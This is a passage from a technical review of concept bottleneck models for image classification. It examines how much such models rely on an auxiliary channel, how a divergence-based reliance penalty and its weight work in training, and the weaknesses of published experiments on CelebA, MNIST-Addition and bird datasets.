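If accuracy rises when a user corrects the concepts, the model must be using them to some extent, but it may still rely heavily on the channel. With an ordinary channel, the bird model improved from 79% to 93% when it received the true concepts. Random concepts lowered its accuracy only to 75%, while random channel values lowered it to 4%. The channel probably outweighs the concepts in most cases, and true concepts probably help mainly when the channel doesn't distinguish between a few similar species.

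Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a model's good response to true concepts does not rule out leakage into the channel. They suggest also testing the model with random concepts, which should reduce accuracy to near chance if the concept set is complete and the model uses it.

Havasi and colleagues used interventions to address the worry that a channel might carry the label and make corrections useless. Their models with a channel and only some of the concepts responded to corrections about as well as a model with all the concepts, except on the bird data when they had only one or two groups of concepts. This is good evidence that corrections can work alongside a channel, but it doesn't measure how many answers depend on the channel.

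A poor response to corrected concepts is also hard to interpret. Debot and Marra note that the response depends partly on the architecture and on whether the corrected values resemble those from training. Zabounidis and colleagues' plain bottleneck has no auxiliary channel to rely on, yet supplying the true concepts lowered its accuracy from 47% to 37% on a version of the bird data with noisier concept labels.

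Correcting a model's concepts can also do harm because the channel stays fixed. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its concept and its channel agree. If both are wrong, the answer is right, and correcting only the concept makes the answer wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the harm from corrections can be arbitrarily large even when a model nearly meets the conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage.

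Verghese and colleagues also tested bird models with 50 concepts and an extra training term that rewards accurate predictions when every concept is correct. Correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, the loss was higher at some intermediate point than at the start. The increases were small, with an average maximum of 0.0054, but a user with time to correct only a few concepts could make the predictions worse.

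### Comparing weights

When the last step is linear, comparing the weights on the concepts with those on the channel can mislead, because the weights depend on the scale of the inputs. Debot and Marra compare the sums of the absolute weights for LRM, where concepts are 0 or 1 but channel values have no fixed range. Multiplying every channel value by 100 and dividing its weights by 100 would cut the total weight on the channel by 99% without changing any prediction or SIS.

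Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input puts the weights on a common scale. A weight of 2 on a concept that is true half the time becomes 1, and a weight of 0.1 on a channel unit with a standard deviation of 30 becomes 3.

Looking only at the largest weights can also be misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model with 22 concepts and 500 channel units was 26 points more accurate than a model without a channel, yet the two shared, on average, 4.31 of their five largest weights per species. Two models without a channel, trained from different random seeds, shared 4.45. This comparison can miss the channel's effect because many small weights can add up. For example, 500 channel units with values of −1 or +1 and weights of 0.1 can move a score by up to 50 in either direction, while five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10.

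Weights on concepts are informative only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. Tapli and colleagues studied models in which both the concept layer and the last layer are linear, so together they form a single linear classifier on the image features. These models exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class set of photographs even with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concept names. Because they have no auxiliary channel, SIS would be 100% and all of the last layer's weight is on the "concepts", so neither measure would show whether the concepts match their names.

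### Four toy models compared

Each of the four invented models below predicts one concept with 90% accuracy. The concept is true for half of the inputs. For models A and B, the correct label is the concept's true value, and the channel carries a separate estimate of the concept that is also 90% accurate. Model A outputs its predicted concept as the label, and model B outputs the channel's estimate.

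Models C and D choose among four equally common labels. The concept narrows these to two, and a second property decides between them. This property is visible in the photograph and independent of the concept. Model C's channel carries it without error. Model D ignores its channel, which only repeats the concept, and always makes the same guess about the second property. Completeness is the exact value from the definition, and SIS replaces the channel with a constant.

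| Question | Measure | A: copies the concept | B: copies the channel | C: needs both | D: ignores the channel and guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the concepts hold all the task information? | Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is the channel free of concept information? | Disentanglement | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does correcting the concept help? | Accuracy before → after | 90% → 100% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 100% | 45% → 50% |
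| How many labels stay the same without the channel? | SIS | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

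## Adding a reliance penalty to training

SIS only measures reliance. To reduce it, Debot and Marra build the same comparison of full and channel-removed predictions into the training objective. Training then looks for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,c,y)} \Big[\log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha \log p(c \mid x) - \beta\, \mathrm{DIV}\big(p(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p(\bar y \mid c, x)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the training examples. The task likelihood, $\log p(y \mid c, x)$, is high when the full prediction gives the true label a high probability. The concept likelihood, $\log p(c \mid x)$, does the same for the concepts, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. DIV is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, such as total variation or KL divergence. Here it compares the full prediction with the channel-removed one, $p(\bar y \mid c, x)$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily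 a difference counts. With $\beta = 0$ the model trains as usual. With a very large $\beta$ the channel can hardly affect the predictions.

The task term moves the full prediction towards the true label. No term compares the channel-removed prediction with the true label, so it becomes accurate only by moving towards the full prediction.

In the formula, the label predictor receives the true concepts. In their experiments, Debot and Marra gave it the predicted concepts instead, so it could learn to allow for the concept predictor's mistakes.

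### One training step

The pseudocode below trains a concept residual model (CRM), whose channel is an embedding. It minimises a loss equal to the negative of the objective. The learned prior, `z0`, is a trainable vector that is the same for every input.

```
for each batch of inputs x, true concepts c and true labels y:

    h      = shared_layers(x)
    s      = concept_predictor(h)         # probability of each concept
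    c_hat  = 1 where s > 0.5, else 0      # no gradient passes back from here
    z      = channel_network(h)

    p_full = label_predictor(c_hat, z)    # full prediction
    p_rem  = label_predictor(c_hat, z0)   # channel-removed prediction

    loss   = cross_entropy(p_full, y)
           + alpha * cross_entropy(s, c)
           + beta  * DIV(p_full, p_rem)

    change all weights, and z0, in the direction that lowers the loss
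```

For the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), the line for `p_rem` applies the whole rulebook instead of inserting `z0`.

Each term of the loss trains only some parts of the model:

| | Concept predictor | Channel network | Label predictor | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task term | – | yes | yes | – |
| Concept term | yes | – | – | – |
| Reliance penalty | – | yes | yes | yes |

The concept predictor is trained only on the concept labels. If it shares no layers with the rest of the model, $\alpha$ only rescales its gradient and has little effect. Only the penalty trains the learned prior, so at $\beta = 0$ the prior stays at its random starting value.

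The penalty moves the channel-removed prediction towards the full one, and the full prediction towards what the concepts support. Stopping the gradient at `p_full` would remove the second effect. The channel network would then receive no gradient from the penalty, which would only train the label predictor to match its full predictions when the channel is removed.

The extra computation is small because only the label predictor runs twice. Espinosa Zarlenga added a different training term that also needs an extra pass through the label predictor, and training a concept embedding model (CEM) took about 10% longer.

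### Why the penalty compares probabilities

The penalty uses a divergence because SIS, though simpler, counts changed labels, and the small adjustments made in training almost never change a label. Suppose the full prediction gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 and the channel-removed prediction gives it 0.30. Raising the 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the divergence slightly, but the labels still differ, so SIS stays the same. The gradient of SIS is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where SIS jumps and has no gradient.

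Debot and Marra suggest total variation or a symmetric KL divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. They don't specify which one they used in their experiments. The choice affects which inputs the penalty works on hardest. The table gives the gradient's size with respect to the score behind the channel-removed probability, before the conversion to a probability:

| Probability of "yes", full and channel-removed | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
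|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.25 |

KL divergence gives a gradient about 25 times larger on the confident disagreement than on the borderline one. Total variation gives a larger gradient on the borderline one, because a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when the score does. Total variation is therefore good at removing borderline label changes but may leave the worst disagreements in place.

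*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* uses a similar penalty to make two separately initialised networks agree. Symmetric KL divergence gave fewer changed labels and higher accuracy than the summed absolute difference, which is twice the total variation. The paper also raises the penalty's weight gradually from zero at the start of training. I would start with symmetric KL for a neural label predictor. For a model that ends in logical rules, total variation is safer because KL divergence can be infinite.

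### How a small divergence limits label changes

A lower divergence usually, but not always, means fewer changed labels. The Google researchers tried two versions of their penalty on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Between independent training runs, 11.6% of labels changed with the first version and 11.5% with the second, but their measure of the difference in probabilities was 18.4% for the first and 28.7% for the second.

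For a yes-or-no label and a threshold of one half, the earlier limit on reliance takes a simpler form. Let $p$ be the full probability of "yes" and $p'$ the channel-removed one. The label can change only if the probability moves at least as far as its distance from one half, so for any distance $t$,

$$P(\text{flip}) \;\le\; P\big(|p - \tfrac12| < t\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p - p'|}{t}.$$

The first term covers the inputs with probabilities close to one half, all of which might change. The second uses Markov's inequality to limit how many of the others can move by $t$ or more. The next table uses invented shares of borderline inputs and an average change in probability of either 0.02 or 0.01.

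| $t$ | Inputs with $p$ within $t$ of one half | Limit if the average change is 0.02 | Limit if the average change is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 22% | 18% |

The inequality holds for every $t$, so the lowest limit in each column applies. If the average change is 0.02, at most 18% of labels change, so the SIS is at least 82%. Halving the average change lowers the limit only to 13%, because borderline inputs contribute 8 points in both cases.

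With a KL penalty, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the average divergence. To guarantee an average change of at most 0.02, the KL divergence must be at most 0.0008. In practice, far fewer labels usually change than this limit allows, so a researcher should still measure SIS after training.

The penalty can also create more borderline inputs. A full prediction of 0.95 is hard to match from weak concepts, and lowering it to 0.70 reduces the divergence but raises the task loss somewhat. The Google researchers saw confidence fall like this when they penalised disagreement between their networks. When they added a term that rewards confident predictions, the share of changed labels on ImageNet fell slightly further, from 11.5% to 11.1%, but the calibration error, which measures the gap between a network's confidence and its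 accuracy, rose from 2.4% to 3.9%. That seems a poor trade if users act on the model's probabilities.

### Choosing β

The weight $\beta$ is an exchange rate: it is the most extra task loss that training will accept to remove one unit of divergence. Suppose training could reach only three models, with these invented values:

| | Task loss | Divergence | Total at β = 0.05 | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 2 |
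|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.320** | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Model B | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.345 | **0.39** | 0.54 |
| Model C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

Going from A to B raises the task loss by 0.04 and lowers the divergence by 0.30, so B is better than A when $\beta$ exceeds $0.04/0.30 \approx 0.13$. Going from B to C raises the task loss by 0.11 and lowers the divergence by 0.10, so C is the best choice when $\beta$ exceeds 1.1. B is the best choice for every $\beta$ between those two values.

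Debot and Marra tried thirteen values of $\beta$: 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In this example, the first six would give A, the next two B and the last five C. Real models vary more smoothly, but a sweep can still produce many nearly identical models and then a very different one. The useful range also depends on the divergence and on whether the code sums or averages over outputs, so a $\beta$ that works well in one project may be useless in another.

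Some models don't have the lowest total at any $\beta$. An example is a model D with a task loss of 0.40 and a divergence of 0.06. It relies on the channel less than B and is more accurate than C, but it lies above the straight line between them, on which a divergence of 0.06 corresponds to a task loss of 0.384. Either B or C therefore has a lower total than D at every $\beta$. If the divergence had to stay below 0.08, D would be the right choice, but a sweep over $\beta$ would return C.

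Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to fixed penalties in general. A weighted sum can reach only the points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, the part that a straight line can touch from below. They recommend stating the required level and adjusting the weight during training. For reliance, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the average divergence $D$, the rule after each step would be

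$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \eta\,(D - \epsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit is 0.05, the current divergence 0.12 and the step size 0.1, $\beta$ rises by 0.007. It keeps rising until the divergence reaches the limit, and falls again when there is room to spare.

Ramirez and colleagues ran one test in which a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for adjusting the weight. Fifteen of the step sizes came within a percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed weights did. Accuracy was 84% with the adjusted weight and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable fixed weight. Adjusting the weight added about 5% to the training time. It can also oscillate, as in the example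 with model D, where plain updates could swing between B and C. In such cases they damp the updates to make them settle.

They also accept that a fixed penalty is the natural choice for a preference without a clear threshold. Preferences about reliance are usually of this kind, because most researchers want to see what they would give up by reducing it before they settle on a level. A lender that must keep changed decisions below 5% would be better off with a constraint. The rule for $\beta$ needs only a number, not a gradient, so the lender could replace $D$ in that rule with the actual share of changed decisions and still use the divergence to train the weights.

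### Ways of satisfying the penalty

A model can reach a low divergence in several ways, and not all of them make its predictions more readable.

The most direct way to lower the penalty is not to use the channel. The label predictor can give it no weight, or the channel network can output the same value for every input. Either way, the model becomes a plain concept bottleneck, with the same accuracy as one.

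A better outcome is that the prediction from the concepts alone improves. An unpenalised model may take information from the channel that the concepts also contain, because training happened to find it there. With the penalty, getting that information from the concepts instead lowers the training loss. If the concepts are complete and the label predictor is flexible enough, this need not reduce accuracy. However large $\beta$ is, a linear label predictor can't compute the label from the concepts if the label is true only when exactly one of two concepts is true.

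The learned prior can also keep the penalty small by matching the model's output for the most common label. Suppose a model ignores its concepts and gets every label from the channel, giving "yes" a probability of 0.99 on 10% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest. If the prior always produces 0.01, the average total variation is only 0.098 and SIS is 90%. If the labels were equally common, no prior could bring the average below 0.49. The model depends entirely on the channel in both cases, but the penalty is a fifth as large when "yes" is rare. With KL divergence the difference is about twofold, with a minimum average of 0.29 when "yes" is rare and 0.64 when the labels are equally common. Computing SIS separately for each label reveals the problem under either penalty.

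A flexible label predictor might also use the concepts only when it receives `z0`, as it could with random zeros. If it is always right both with and without `z0`, the labels always match, even though the full prediction does not depend on the concepts. This agreement is hard to maintain when the two computations are imperfect, because they will make different mistakes. Two independent yes-or-no predictions that are each right 90% of the time agree on only 82% of inputs. If both computations are nearly perfect, a concept intervention would reveal the problem, since changing a concept would not change the full prediction.

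Finally, the information can move from the channel into the concepts. Suppose crows and ravens are equally common and share all the listed concepts, and the label predictor receives the concept probabilities themselves. If the task loss also trains the concept predictor, it can learn to output 0.99 for "black wings" on crows and 0.95 on ravens. This raises the concept loss by an average of about 0.02, while telling the two species apart lowers the task loss by up to 0.69. The full and channel-removed predictions both use the altered probabilities, so they agree, the penalty is zero and SIS is 100%. A higher $\beta$ favours this route, because the penalty would apply if the same information went through the channel.

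### Closing the route through the concepts

Debot and Marra take two precautions against hidden information. They threshold each concept at 50% before the label predictor receives it, so 0.99 and 0.95 both become 1. They also stop the task gradient from reaching the concept predictor through the concepts.

Blocking the gradient is not enough without the threshold. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues that reached 69% accuracy instead of 50%, the concept predictor finished training before training on the task began. Its probabilities still reflected where each digit lay relative to the others, and the label predictor learned to use this information.

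The threshold would not be enough either if gradients could pass through it. A plain threshold has a gradient of zero, but a common workaround treats it as the identity function when computing gradients. The concept predictor could then learn to output "no" for "black wings" on ravens, which would be wrong but would help the label predictor identify the species. With both precautions in place, no gradient trains the concept predictor to help with the label. Some information can still get through by accident. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

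The separation is also incomplete in some of Debot and Marra's models. For MNIST-Addition, the concept predictor and the channel read the output of the same image network, which the task gradient trains through the channel. In CEM and the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), the concept predictor is a single linear layer on top of the embeddings that form the channel. Training on the task therefore changes the features these models use to predict concepts. This affects the concepts less than training them directly on the task would, because no gradient is computed for how changing a concept would affect the label prediction. But the concept predictor's mistakes could still come to depend on the label. For CelebA, CRM, the linear residual model (LRM) and CMR avoid the problem because their concept and channel networks are separate and read features from a network that Debot and Marra did not train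 further. Elsewhere, a researcher could use two image networks or stop the channel's gradient before the shared layers.

Both precautions can reduce accuracy. The threshold turns 0.51 and 0.99 into the same "yes", so the label predictor can't give less weight to an uncertain concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a stricter method that trains the two halves of a bottleneck entirely separately and gives the label predictor the true concepts. It attributes this method's drop in performance to the lack of communication between the halves during training. Debot and Marra's use of predicted concepts should recover part of this loss, because the label predictor learns which concepts are often wrong. Yes-or-no concepts also help with interventions, since a corrected value looks like the values the label predictor saw in training.

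The penalty can greatly reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. As $\beta$ rises, a model with thresholded concepts approaches a hard bottleneck, and in Marcou and colleagues' test with 22 bird concepts, a hard bottleneck was 17 points less accurate than a black box. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such losses unacceptable and defends what he calls benign leakage. He requires each concept's representation to split into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder that supplies what the concept set lacks. That remainder is effectively an auxiliary channel. Thresholding the concepts forces most of the extra information into the channel, where a researcher can remove it and count the labels that change.

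### Running a sweep

The effect of a given $\beta$ can't be known in advance, so the practical method is to train with many values and plot accuracy against SIS. Debot and Marra combined thirteen values with three embedding sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 117 training runs per design. One can use fewer runs by starting with a few widely spaced values, including zero, and adding more only where SIS jumps between neighbouring values.

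The unpenalised model has no trained prior, so it needs a different replacement from the others. To make all the points comparable, a researcher can freeze each finished model and use Li and Janson's method to fit a new constant to its full predictions.

Researchers should use validation data to choose among the trained models. Debot and Marra set aside a tenth of the training set as validation data. Choosing on the test set would favour models that scored well on it partly by luck, so the chosen model's accuracy would be overstated. If 39 configurations were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would look about 1.1 points better than it is. Plots that keep only the efficient points (models that no other model beats on both accuracy and SIS) have the same bias. After choosing a model, the researcher can compute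 its final accuracy and SIS once on the test set.

The plot should show every seed separately. Near a switching value, such as 0.13 in the example, one seed may produce a model like A and another a model like B. If their scores were 60% and 95%, the average of 77.5% would describe neither model. Debot and Marra show the curves for one seed in the main text and for the other two in an appendix, so readers can check whether the measured trade-offs depend on the seed.

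## What the experiments with the penalty found

Debot and Marra trained five kinds of model with and without the reliance penalty: the concept residual model (CRM), the concept embedding model (CEM), the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) and the linear residual model (LRM). Models trained only for accuracy had a low Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), which means that many of their labels changed without the channel. The penalty raised SIS, but models lost anywhere from almost none to almost all of their accuracy, depending on why they were using the channel.

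CelebA has about 200,000 photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Debot and Marra used three as labels (male, young and attractive) and the other 37 as concepts, such as blond hair and make-up. These concepts don't fully determine the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are the digits in the two images. They determine the sum, but the label predictor has to learn which of the 19 possible sums each of the 100 pairs of digits gives. For each design, Debot and Marra ran the sweep of 117 training runs described above.

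Most of the results appear as plots of accuracy against SIS. Some accuracies from the earlier CMR paper by Debot and colleagues help interpret these plots, because that paper also tested plain concept bottlenecks, which have no channel. It used no reliance penalty, and its three CelebA labels were wavy hair, black hair and male. An input counted as correct only if the model predicted all its labels correctly. The middle column is for a version of MNIST-Addition without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1.

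| Accuracy (%) in Debot and colleagues | MNIST-Addition | Without concepts for 0 and 1 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, linear label predictor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Plain bottleneck, neural label predictor | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| CEM | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 |
| Black-box network | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 |

On CelebA, a neural label predictor is only about 1 point better than a linear one, but CEM is 15 points better than either, so the plain bottlenecks mainly lack information. On MNIST-Addition, the concepts contain the information, but a linear predictor can't use it as a neural one can. Even without a channel, the neural predictor does better than CEM, which has one.

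### When concepts are missing

On CelebA, Debot and Marra used the penalty to produce a range of models, from accurate ones that relied on the channel to less accurate ones that relied on it less. A user can choose among them. With a large enough penalty, a model can do no better than a plain bottleneck, so reducing reliance can lower accuracy by at most the difference between an unpenalised model and a plain bottleneck.

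The same gap limits SIS for any model that keeps its accuracy. In the version of MNIST-Addition without concepts for 0 and 1, a label predictor that uses only the concepts can't tell those two digits apart. If all digits are equally common, 64% of image pairs contain neither digit. In the other 36%, the predictor's best guess is right half the time, so its accuracy is at most 82%. CMR reached 94.7%, so removing its channel must change at least about 13% of its answers. A penalty therefore can't raise its SIS above about 87% without lowering its accuracy.

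Debot and colleagues also removed CelebA concepts step by step. The plain bottlenecks lost much of their accuracy, while CMR stayed accurate with any number of concepts. They presented this as a strength of CMR, but it also implies that CMR relied more on the channel as it had fewer concepts, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

In Debot and Marra's CelebA experiments, the most accurate LRM trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate one trained without it. With about 20,000 test photographs, as in CelebA's standard split, the standard error of an accuracy near 85% is up to 0.25 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

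They then inspected these two models' linear-layer weights for the label "young". Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights were on channel units such as "z11", which have no meaning to a reader. With the penalty, the large weights were on concepts such as grey hair, and most of the total weight had moved from the channel to the concepts.

This result is useful for anyone who wants to interpret such a model, but like any comparison of weights, it depends on the scale of the channel values, which Debot and Marra didn't standardise. They also picked the penalised model for its accuracy, which favours small penalty weights, and they don't report its SIS alongside the comparison. The two accuracies therefore show that some penalised model loses almost no accuracy, but not how much accuracy a model must give up to reach a high SIS.

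Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two existing ways to encourage the use of concepts, again on CelebA and only for CRM. Dropout randomly zeroes the channel, as described earlier, while "detach" trains a concept-only predictor and adds the channel's output to it. Dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy, and detach raised it only slightly. The penalty raised it more than either did.

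The comparison may be somewhat unfair to dropout. For a model trained with dropout, zero is the natural replacement when computing SIS, but Debot and Marra's stated rule was to use the average embedding for every model trained without the penalty, which would include the dropout models. The label predictor was not trained to treat that average as a sign of a missing channel, so the measured SIS could be too low. They also tried twelve non-zero penalty weights but only four non-zero dropout rates (their list has 0.8 twice and omits 0.6), and a finer sweep gives a method more chances to produce an efficient model.

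### When the last step is too simple

A model may need its channel even when the concepts are complete, as with the label that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true (a function called XOR). A linear layer computes $w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b$ and answers "yes" if the result is positive. To be right in all four cases it would need

$$w_1 + b > 0,\qquad w_2 + b > 0,\qquad b \le 0,\qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0.$$

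Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These can't both be true, so a linear layer gets at least one case wrong.

Debot and Marra use two channel signals, $z_1$ for "the first and not the second" and $z_2$ for the reverse. The layer can compute $z_1 + z_2 - 0.5$ and ignore the concepts. If zeros then replace the channel, the score is always −0.5 and every answer is "no".

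Another solution uses the channel less. A single unit $z$ is 1 only when both concepts are true, and the layer computes $c_1 + c_2 - 2z - 0.5$. Without the channel, this becomes "at least one is true", which is wrong in only one case:

| First concept | Second concept | Two channel units: with → without | One channel unit: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no → no | no → no |
| true | false | yes → no | yes → yes |
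| false | true | yes → no | yes → yes |
| true | true | no → no | no → yes |
| | | **SIS 50%** | **SIS 75%** |

The SIS values hold when the four cases are equally common. Both models are always right, so ordinary training does not favour the second, but the penalty does. However, 75% is the limit for a perfectly accurate model with a linear last layer.

MNIST-Addition contains the same conflict many times. The output for the sum 7 must be "yes" for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 and "no" for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. A linear layer computes each pair's score by adding one weight for the first digit and one for the second. The two "yes" pairs use the same four weights as the two "no" pairs, so their scores have the same total. The "yes" scores therefore can't both be positive while the "no" scores are both negative.

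Training makes the model's outputs less confident. For the sum 9, every first digit has exactly one partner out of ten that works, so knowing one digit doesn't help predict whether the sum is 9. A linear layer minimises its loss on that output by giving 9 a probability of 10% on every pair. That is below the threshold of 50%, so the model never answers 9. This probably explains most of the 0.0% in the earlier table.

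This leaves little room for SIS, which can't exceed $1 - |a - b|$ for accuracies $a$ with the channel and $b$ without it. With $b$ near zero, the limit becomes

$$\mathrm{SIS} \le 1 - a.$$

A model with 90% accuracy can have an SIS of at most 10%. Debot and Marra found that LRM and DCR models were either very accurate and completely dependent on the channel, or very inaccurate and independent of it. A high SIS has no value in the second case, because the two predictions agree mostly when neither gives a sum.

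CMR had the same all-or-nothing trade-off, although it should have been able to avoid it. Without its channel, CMR applies all its rules and answers "yes" if any of them holds, so eight rules, from "0 and 7" to "7 and 0", would give the right answer for the sum 7 on every pair. Debot and Marra concluded that CMR seems unable to use its more expressive rulebook.

A change in the training set-up may be partly responsible. In Debot and colleagues' 2024 experiments, CMR learned all the correct rules for MNIST-Addition in every run. They used an extra training term that rewards a rule for resembling the concepts of the "yes" inputs for which the model selects it. Without this term, a rule that ignores a concept fits those inputs as well as a rule that requires it. Training can then settle on rules that are nearly always true, so that the answer depends on the network that selects them. Applying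 the whole rulebook would then give "yes" for almost every input.

Debot and Marra set this term to zero, reasoning that a user would adjust it to get rules of a preferred length. Their MNIST-Addition setup also differed from the 2024 one, in which the rule selector received the predicted concepts instead of image features and training lasted 300 epochs instead of 80. Running the penalised CMR with the term switched on would help to distinguish a weakness of the design from an effect of the settings. It might still fail, because the term applies only to "yes" inputs. The model may pick a rule to answer "no" on one pair of digits, and that same rule may hold on another pair where the answer should also be "no".

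Debot and Marra's own repair, CMR*, gets its rules from decision trees. They fit trees to the true concepts and labels, starting at a depth of 1 and increasing it until a tree has more than 17 rules for "yes" or the depth exceeds 40. They then keep the rules from the tree with the best validation accuracy. CMR* receives these rules and may learn three more. With enough rules, it achieved near-perfect accuracy and SIS on MNIST-Addition.

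This shows that a rule-based model with a good enough rulebook can be accurate and independent of its channel. But the decision tree had already solved the task, so this isn't evidence that training with the penalty can find such a rulebook. In the 2024 experiments, a plain bottleneck with a decision tree reached 96.7% on MNIST-Addition without a channel. A user who has that tree may not need CMR*, unless other labels in the same application lack concepts.

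### When the model doesn't need its channel

CRM and CEM end in neural networks, which can learn addition from the digit concepts, so their channels are unnecessary on MNIST-Addition. The versions trained only for accuracy still had a low SIS. With the penalty, both models kept their high accuracy and, according to Debot and Marra, effectively became concept bottleneck models.

A likely cause is that the task loss trains the channel directly, while the concept predictor learns only from the concept labels. Early in training the thresholded concepts are often wrong, so the label predictor can reduce its loss faster by using the channel. Once the concepts become accurate, the remaining loss may be too small to make the label predictor switch to them. The ordinary objective also does not favour readable concepts over an unreadable channel that works equally well.

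The channel can also keep information that thresholding removes. If an image looks 60% like a 4 and 40% like a 9, the concepts record only a 4, but the embedding can preserve that uncertainty. This could justify using the channel on a few ambiguous images, but hardly justifies widespread reliance, since the plain neural bottleneck in the 2024 experiments was 5 points more accurate than CEM.

Of the three reasons for using a channel, convenience is the one that most clearly justifies the penalty. It is hard to detect without a sweep over penalty strengths, because the full model's accuracy looks the same whether the channel is necessary or only convenient. If SIS rises with the penalty and accuracy doesn't change, the model didn't need the channel for those inputs.

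### Correcting the concepts

A model that relies less on its channel should respond more when a user corrects its concepts. To test this, Debot and Marra took the most accurate unpenalised configuration of each design and retrained it with different penalty weights. They then corrected more and more concepts in a random order and measured accuracy after each step. The penalised models benefited more from the corrections.

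Suppose the images show 4 and 3, but the model misreads the 4 as a 9 and answers 12. If the channel also encodes a 9, a model that relies on the channel will still answer 12 after the user corrects the concept to 4, while a model that uses the concepts will change its answer to 7.

These results use the channel's real value throughout rather than a replacement, so the difference between the models must come from how they combine the channel with the concepts. This is good evidence that the penalty changes the model and doesn't only improve the score.

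The intermediate points on the curves are less informative than the end points. Marking the misread image as a 4 without removing the 9 labels it as two digits at once, a combination the label predictor has rarely or never seen. The order of the corrections therefore matters, and Debot and Marra describe generating a single random order. A penalised model may start from a lower accuracy, especially on CelebA, and so have more room to improve, which makes the accuracy reached after correction a fairer comparison than the size of the gain.

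### The two groups had different replacements

The main weakness in the SIS results is that the replacement was the average embedding for models trained without the penalty but the learned prior for models trained with it. Part of the gap in SIS may therefore come from a better replacement rather than lower reliance.

This part could be large. In Li and Janson's experiment, the best constant typically did only a third as much damage as the average value. If the average embedding changed 60% of a model's labels and the same ratio applied, the best constant would change only 20%, and the same model's SIS would be 80% instead of 40%. The ratio may be quite different here, because Li and Janson measured loss in a language model, not changed labels in an image classifier.

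The problem doesn't affect all the findings equally:

- For LRM, the average embedding produces the average score from the channel, so it can't put the label predictor into a strange state. It can still be a poor choice of constant.
- The all-or-nothing result for LRM on MNIST-Addition doesn't depend on the constant, because any constant leaves a linear function of the concepts.
- CRM and CEM are the most exposed. Their neural label predictors may behave unpredictably at an average embedding that no real image produces. The finding that models use a channel they don't need comes from these two designs.

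As a control, the researcher would freeze every finished model, whether or not it was trained with the penalty, and fit a new constant to each, as suggested above for sweeps. They would keep the constant with the lowest divergence on the validation data and use it to compute SIS on the test set.

Suppose an unpenalised model has an SIS of 40% with the average embedding and a penalised one has 95% with its learned prior. If using a fitted constant instead of the average embedding raises the unpenalised model's SIS to 75%, the penalty accounts for about 20 points of the gap instead of 55. If the SIS rises only to 45%, the penalty accounts for about 50 points, close to the original estimate.

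MNIST-Addition is a better dataset to start with than CelebA. On CelebA, a fitted constant can produce agreement by favouring a common label, so a researcher would also need the scores for each label. On MNIST-Addition, the most common sum, 9, accounts for only 10% of the pairs, so a constant that always led to 9 would match very few correct predictions.

Debot and Marra's grid already includes something close to this control, so the check would require no new training. At a penalty weight of 0.0001, the penalty hardly affects the rest of the model, but it still trains the prior, which receives no other gradient. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small weight shouldn't slow the prior down much. If SIS jumps between a weight of 0 and a weight of 0.0001 while accuracy stays the same, most of that jump probably comes from the replacement.

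Without using a replacement, another group found further evidence that CEM relies on its channel. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained CEMs on the bird dataset, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the models' concept scores alone. They did this with two sets of concept labels. One gives every photograph of a species the same labels, while the other records what an annotator saw in each photograph.

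| Accuracy (%) in Saralajew and colleagues | Labels per species | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, full prediction | 76.9 | 67.5 |
| Classifier on CEM's concept scores | 69.7 | 52.2 |
| Classifier on CEM's thresholded concepts | 69.5 | 38.8 |
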